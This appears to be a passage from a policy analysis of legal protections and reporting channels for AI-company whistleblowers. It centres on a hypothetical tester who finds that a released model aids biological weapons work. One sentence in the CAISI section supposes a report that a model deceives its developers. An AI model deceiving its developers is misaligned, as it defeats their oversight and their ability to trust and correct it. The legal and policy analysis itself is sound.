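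Most of the benefits LawAI describes do not require limiting reports to a single recipient. Congress could name a default office, require it to assess every insider report by a deadline, and still protect people who went to the Attorney General or a committee. The only strong reason to exclude other recipients is the concern about trade secrets. Congress could address much of this concern by protecting employees who share technical documents only when they send them to the secure office, while leaving them free to tell the other recipients that a danger exists.

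### Going public

None of these proposals lists the press or the public as a recipient. Gitau and colleagues argue that an employee must therefore choose between official channels that may have failed and losing all protection. They would protect public disclosure if the employee meets any one of three conditions: they have already reported and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable time, they reasonably believe the danger is imminent and serious, or they reasonably believe that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. An employee who saw an imminent and serious danger could therefore go straight to a journalist.

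The proposal excludes classified information, but this would not solve the problem in the tester's case because a private company's test results are usually not classified, even when they contain partial instructions for making a weapon. The proposal would be safer if it protected warning the public that the model is dangerous, but not publishing the transcripts.

### Preemption of state law

Both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would also override some state AI laws. Section 121 of the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development includes training, testing, and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The ban would not affect laws of general applicability, common-law claims, or state laws on what happens after a model is released.

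It is unclear whether SB 53's employee protection would survive. A company could argue that SB 53 regulates AI development and that its whistleblower section must fall with the rest. The tester could answer that a ban on punishing staff regulates employment. The tester's argument seems stronger, especially because the report is about a model already on the market, but the tester would have to rely on it before any court had ruled.

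Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code would almost certainly survive preemption, because it applies to employers in every industry. The general whistleblower statutes in New York and Illinois would almost certainly survive too. If preemption removed SB 53's duties on companies, a California employee could still use section 1102.5 to report a breach of the similar federal duties that would replace them. The serious loss would come if the courts decided that preemption also removed SB 53's protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. Section 113 would make up for that loss only if the cross-reference to the Whistleblower Protection Act works.

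The FRONTIER Act's preemption has no end date but covers fewer subjects. States could not impose new duties on AI developers concerning incident reporting, outside audits or transparency about catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the preemption targets. But the bill defines transparency and incident reporting as disclosures by a developer, so SB 53's protection for disclosures by employees would probably remain. In that case, California's attorney general could still receive the tester's report but might be unable to enforce most of SB 53 against the company. The attorney general could regain some of that power by opting in to the federal system, which would let the state office receive companies' incident reports and sue over breaches of the federal rules.

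## A specialist AI body as recipient

Assessing the tester's report on biological weapons requires people who can check its technical claims, and few of the offices discussed so far employ many. Some governments have bodies whose main work is testing or supervising advanced AI models. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The European Union has the AI Office and the United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute.

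### The case for a testing body

CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to evaluate their models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that these evaluations focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so the tester's claim falls within CAISI's normal work. Its staff may have examined the same model before the company released it. They could compare the tester's transcripts with their own results and put the same questions to the released version to see whether its filters block them. A prosecutor would have to find outside experts before starting.

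CAISI is probably also better prepared to keep the material secret. It works with unreleased models, so it should have the experience with sensitive AI information that LawAI wants in a recipient.

Familiarity with the model also has a drawback. If CAISI tested the model before release and found nothing alarming, the whistleblower's report implies that CAISI missed something. Its staff might welcome the correction, but they would also have a reason to defend their earlier work.

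### What CAISI can do today

CAISI depends on companies' cooperation because it has no power to make them hand over records, delay a release or repair a safeguard. Under earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST was to receive major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier company or provide for public transparency about the tests. If the tester's employer refused to discuss the report, CAISI could still test the version on sale, as any customer could, and send its findings to another agency.

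President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), did not give CAISI more power and does not mention it. The order directs several departments to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, and they need only consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

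The order has no provision for insider reports. Its testing process covers only cyber capabilities, so it would exclude the tester's findings about biology. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Officials finalised the voluntary framework in August, but the White House had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Employees therefore could not have checked what the companies had agreed to do.

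### A centre that keeps changing

The centre's name and mission have changed with the administration. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. The Congressional Research Service describes a wider shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting models from cyberattacks. A report about weapons would fit either mission, but a centre focused on security might be less interested in a report that a model deceives its developers.

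By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

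Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had become an informal part of the centre's chain of command. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

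Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Both could be right. The White House has some influence over companies even without a statute. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. But the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The tester's more immediate worry is that political staff who negotiate with the company might read the report alongside the biologists.

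### Whether a report to CAISI would be protected

The federal bills protect reports to a "regulatory or law enforcement agency". On a plain reading, CAISI is neither, because it tests models and develops voluntary guidance. The tester could argue that the relevant agency is the whole Commerce Department, which regulates exports, among other things. That argument is reasonable, and courts often read whistleblower laws generously, but it is too uncertain to risk a job on. A tester who wanted CAISI to see the evidence would be safer reporting to the Justice Department or a congressional committee and asking it to consult CAISI.

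SB 53 uses the broader term "federal authority" without defining it, and CAISI probably qualifies. The statute does not require the authority to have enforcement powers, and it protects reports of dangers that break no law. If "authority" meant only bodies that could enforce a law against the danger, the term would be nearly useless for those reports. A company could respond that "authority" implies power over others, which CAISI lacks. No court appears to have settled the point.

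Moving staff to the White House would make this harder. An official there might still count as a federal authority under SB 53, but the Office of Science and Technology Policy is even less likely than CAISI to count as a "regulatory agency."

### CAISI under the June draft

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 discussion draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, would make CAISI much more like a regulator. CAISI would receive companies' reports of critical safety incidents and their confidential reports on catastrophic risk. Large developers would also have to hire licensed independent auditors twice a year, and the auditors would send their reports to CAISI's director.

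| | CAISI in late 2026 | CAISI under the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Annual funding | $10 million | $100 million authorised, plus fees |
| Information from developers | Voluntary agreements | Mandatory incident and audit reports |
| Rules it can make | Voluntary guidance only | Binding rules for auditors and audits |
| Power to take a model off the market | No | No |
| Duration | At the administration's discretion | Three years |

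The draft's whistleblower section does not name CAISI as a recipient. CAISI would probably still count as a "regulatory agency" because it would write rules and grant licences, so a report to it would be a protected disclosure if the subject also qualified. Adding CAISI to the list of recipients would remove the doubt.

CAISI would also have to run a confidential channel for incident reports from companies and the public, like the one in the FRONTIER Act. This is the closest the draft comes to proposing that CAISI receive insider reports. An employee could use the channel to report that a model's safeguards had failed, but here too the director would not be required to review reports unless they came from companies. Only staff who needed the information would have access to it. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies, which might help get reports from CAISI to an enforcer but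 would also increase the number of people who saw them.

If CAISI took the report seriously, it could require an extra audit of a large developer. The auditor would be entitled to see unredacted records and question staff, and could recommend changes. The draft sets no fine for refusing an extra audit, although the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance. The company would have to describe the steps, "if any", it had taken on the auditor's recommendations, so it could accept the audit, decline to change the model and keep selling it.

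Under one clause of the draft, no government could regulate an activity using information about it that a developer provided to CAISI as part of the centre's general duties. The clause applies to organisations, so it would not restrict the use of a report from an individual employee, which could make an insider report especially valuable. However, the draft expressly exempts developers' information and audit material from public records requests, but not reports from individuals. Existing exemptions for trade secrets and personal privacy would probably cover much of the tester's report, but a whistleblower would want more certainty.

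### The Bureau of Industry and Security

In 2025, LawAI suggested another Commerce Department office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), as a recipient, but the suggestion depended on the Biden administration's reporting requirements surviving. Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to tell the government about models they were training above a threshold of computing power. BIS would have been familiar with the developers and used to protecting their secrets.

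Trump revoked that order in January 2025. BIS had proposed a detailed rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finished it. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, no model had reached the order's main threshold of 10^26 computing operations before the revocation. If so, BIS had little time to build the experience LawAI had in mind. LawAI's suggestion depended on the requirements continuing "in some form", and without them the case for BIS is much weaker.

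BIS's one advantage over CAISI is that it is clearly a regulatory agency under the federal bills, since it enforces export controls and can investigate and penalise companies. It would be a sensible recipient for a report that a company had illegally sent controlled technology abroad, but the tester's company has released a dangerous model to the public, which export law may not forbid.

### Expertise or enforcement power

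The choice between CAISI and an enforcement agency depends partly on which one's weakness is easier to fix. An enforcement agency that lacks technical expertise can borrow a specialist, such as a biologist. Ganz and Koch's test of expertise allows for this, and CAISI could provide the help without receiving the reports itself. CAISI would have more difficulty gaining the power to fine companies, because Congress has to create that power and someone has to be willing to use it.

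Keeping the testers separate from the enforcers may also protect CAISI's access to models. Companies give CAISI early access voluntarily, and they may become less open if the people testing their models also collect accusations from their staff. The June draft appears to take this concern seriously, since it bans the use of developers' information for regulation. The concern is much weaker once the law makes access compulsory, because companies can no longer withdraw it.

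If an enforcement agency borrows experts, they need not come from CAISI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the NSA both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. The paper proposes independent checks by federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' money. The proposal concerns cyber benchmarks, but the same centres could check an insider report for an attorney general. Using them would also avoid asking CAISI to judge its own earlier test. The main drawback is that more people would handle the transcripts and might be able to work out who sent them.

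### The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

The European AI Office has both technical staff and legal power. It is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. On 24 November 2025, the Commission launched an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the Act directly to the Office. In their guide, Ganz and Koch call it the world's first whistleblowing channel specialising in AI. Both advised the Office on the tool, so they have some stake in its success.

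The tool is for people with a current or past professional connection to a model provider, including contractors. They can write in any official EU language, attach documents and withhold their names. The system encrypts the report and gives the sender a secure inbox, where staff can ask questions and provide updates without learning who the sender is. This helps with technical reports, because the first reader will nearly always need to ask how the tester ran the test.

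The Office has had strong powers to follow up since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from the provider, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, the Commission can restrict the model's availability in the EU or order its withdrawal. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

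The whistleblower tool came before the legal protection because different parts of the AI Act took effect at different times. Providers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, so people could already report breaches. Article 87, which applies the EU Whistleblowing Directive to breaches of the Act, took effect only on 2 August 2026. Until then, for more than eight months, people using the tool had to rely mainly on confidentiality. The Directive might have protected some of them if their reports also concerned a field it already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

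In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk AI systems. The proposal did not change Article 87, so the delay should not have affected whistleblowers. Protection still depends on national law, because member states carry out an EU directive by passing their own laws. An employee should therefore check that their country's law covers the AI Act.

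The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same conditions as those who report to national authorities. It covers contractors, volunteers and former staff. Once a whistleblower shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for other reasons. The Directive sets deadlines of 7 days and 3 months for replies from national authorities. That wording does not bind the Commission, so the AI Office may reply promptly in practice but has no legal duty to do so.

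### The tester in Europe

Suppose the tester works in Paris and the company sells its model across the EU. The release may well break EU law, even though it broke no law in California. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, which include serious threats to public health and safety that could spread at scale. If the company knew that its model gave expert help with biological weapons and released it without adequate safeguards, the tester would have good grounds to suspect a breach. The tester could report it to the AI Office with protection, and the Office would have a legal duty to enforce against the company.

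The Directive also treats disclosing trade secrets as lawful if the report meets its conditions. It can protect a person who goes public if the authorities do not take appropriate action in time or the danger is imminent.

The protection covers breaches of EU law, which the Directive defines to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, but not danger as such. A company might assess the risk properly, adopt every reasonable safeguard and still leave a danger that worries the tester. The model might also fall below the Act's threshold for systemic risk, which the law presumes is met at 10^25 computing operations. In either case the tester could use the tool, but the company might argue that the report was not about a breach. To be protected, the tester would need reasonable grounds to believe that it was. Illinois and New York protect reports of danger more directly, though neither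 has a recipient with the AI Office's powers.

A tester in San Francisco could submit a report through the tool, and the AI Office could investigate any model on the EU market. But the Directive relies on national employment laws in Europe, which would probably not stop a dismissal in California. SB 53 would not protect the tester either, because the AI Office is not a federal authority.

### The United Kingdom

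British law protects reports of danger even when no law has been broken. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can make a protected disclosure about a danger to the health or safety of any individual, and the tester's report would fit easily. How much the worker must show depends on who receives the report. Ministers keep a list of "prescribed persons", mostly regulators, each covering particular subjects. A worker who reports to one of them must reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's subjects and that the information is substantially true. Reports to most other outside recipients must meet further conditions, including that the disclosure was reasonable in all the circumstances.

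The AI Security Institute was not on the UK's list of prescribed persons in 2025. It is part of a government department and has no regulatory powers, while most bodies on the list are regulators. A tester in London could instead try the Health and Safety Executive, which is prescribed for some risks to the public from work activities but mainly deals with hazards such as machinery and chemicals. Members of Parliament are also on the list but, like members of Congress, they lack technical staff.

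Ministers could add the Institute to the list of prescribed persons by order, without a new Act of Parliament. That would give British workers a protected route to a body with roughly eight times CAISI's budget. Prescribed persons generally have to publish annual figures on the disclosures they receive, so outsiders could also see whether workers were using the route. The Institute would still have to persuade the company to act, or pass the report to someone who could compel the company to do so.
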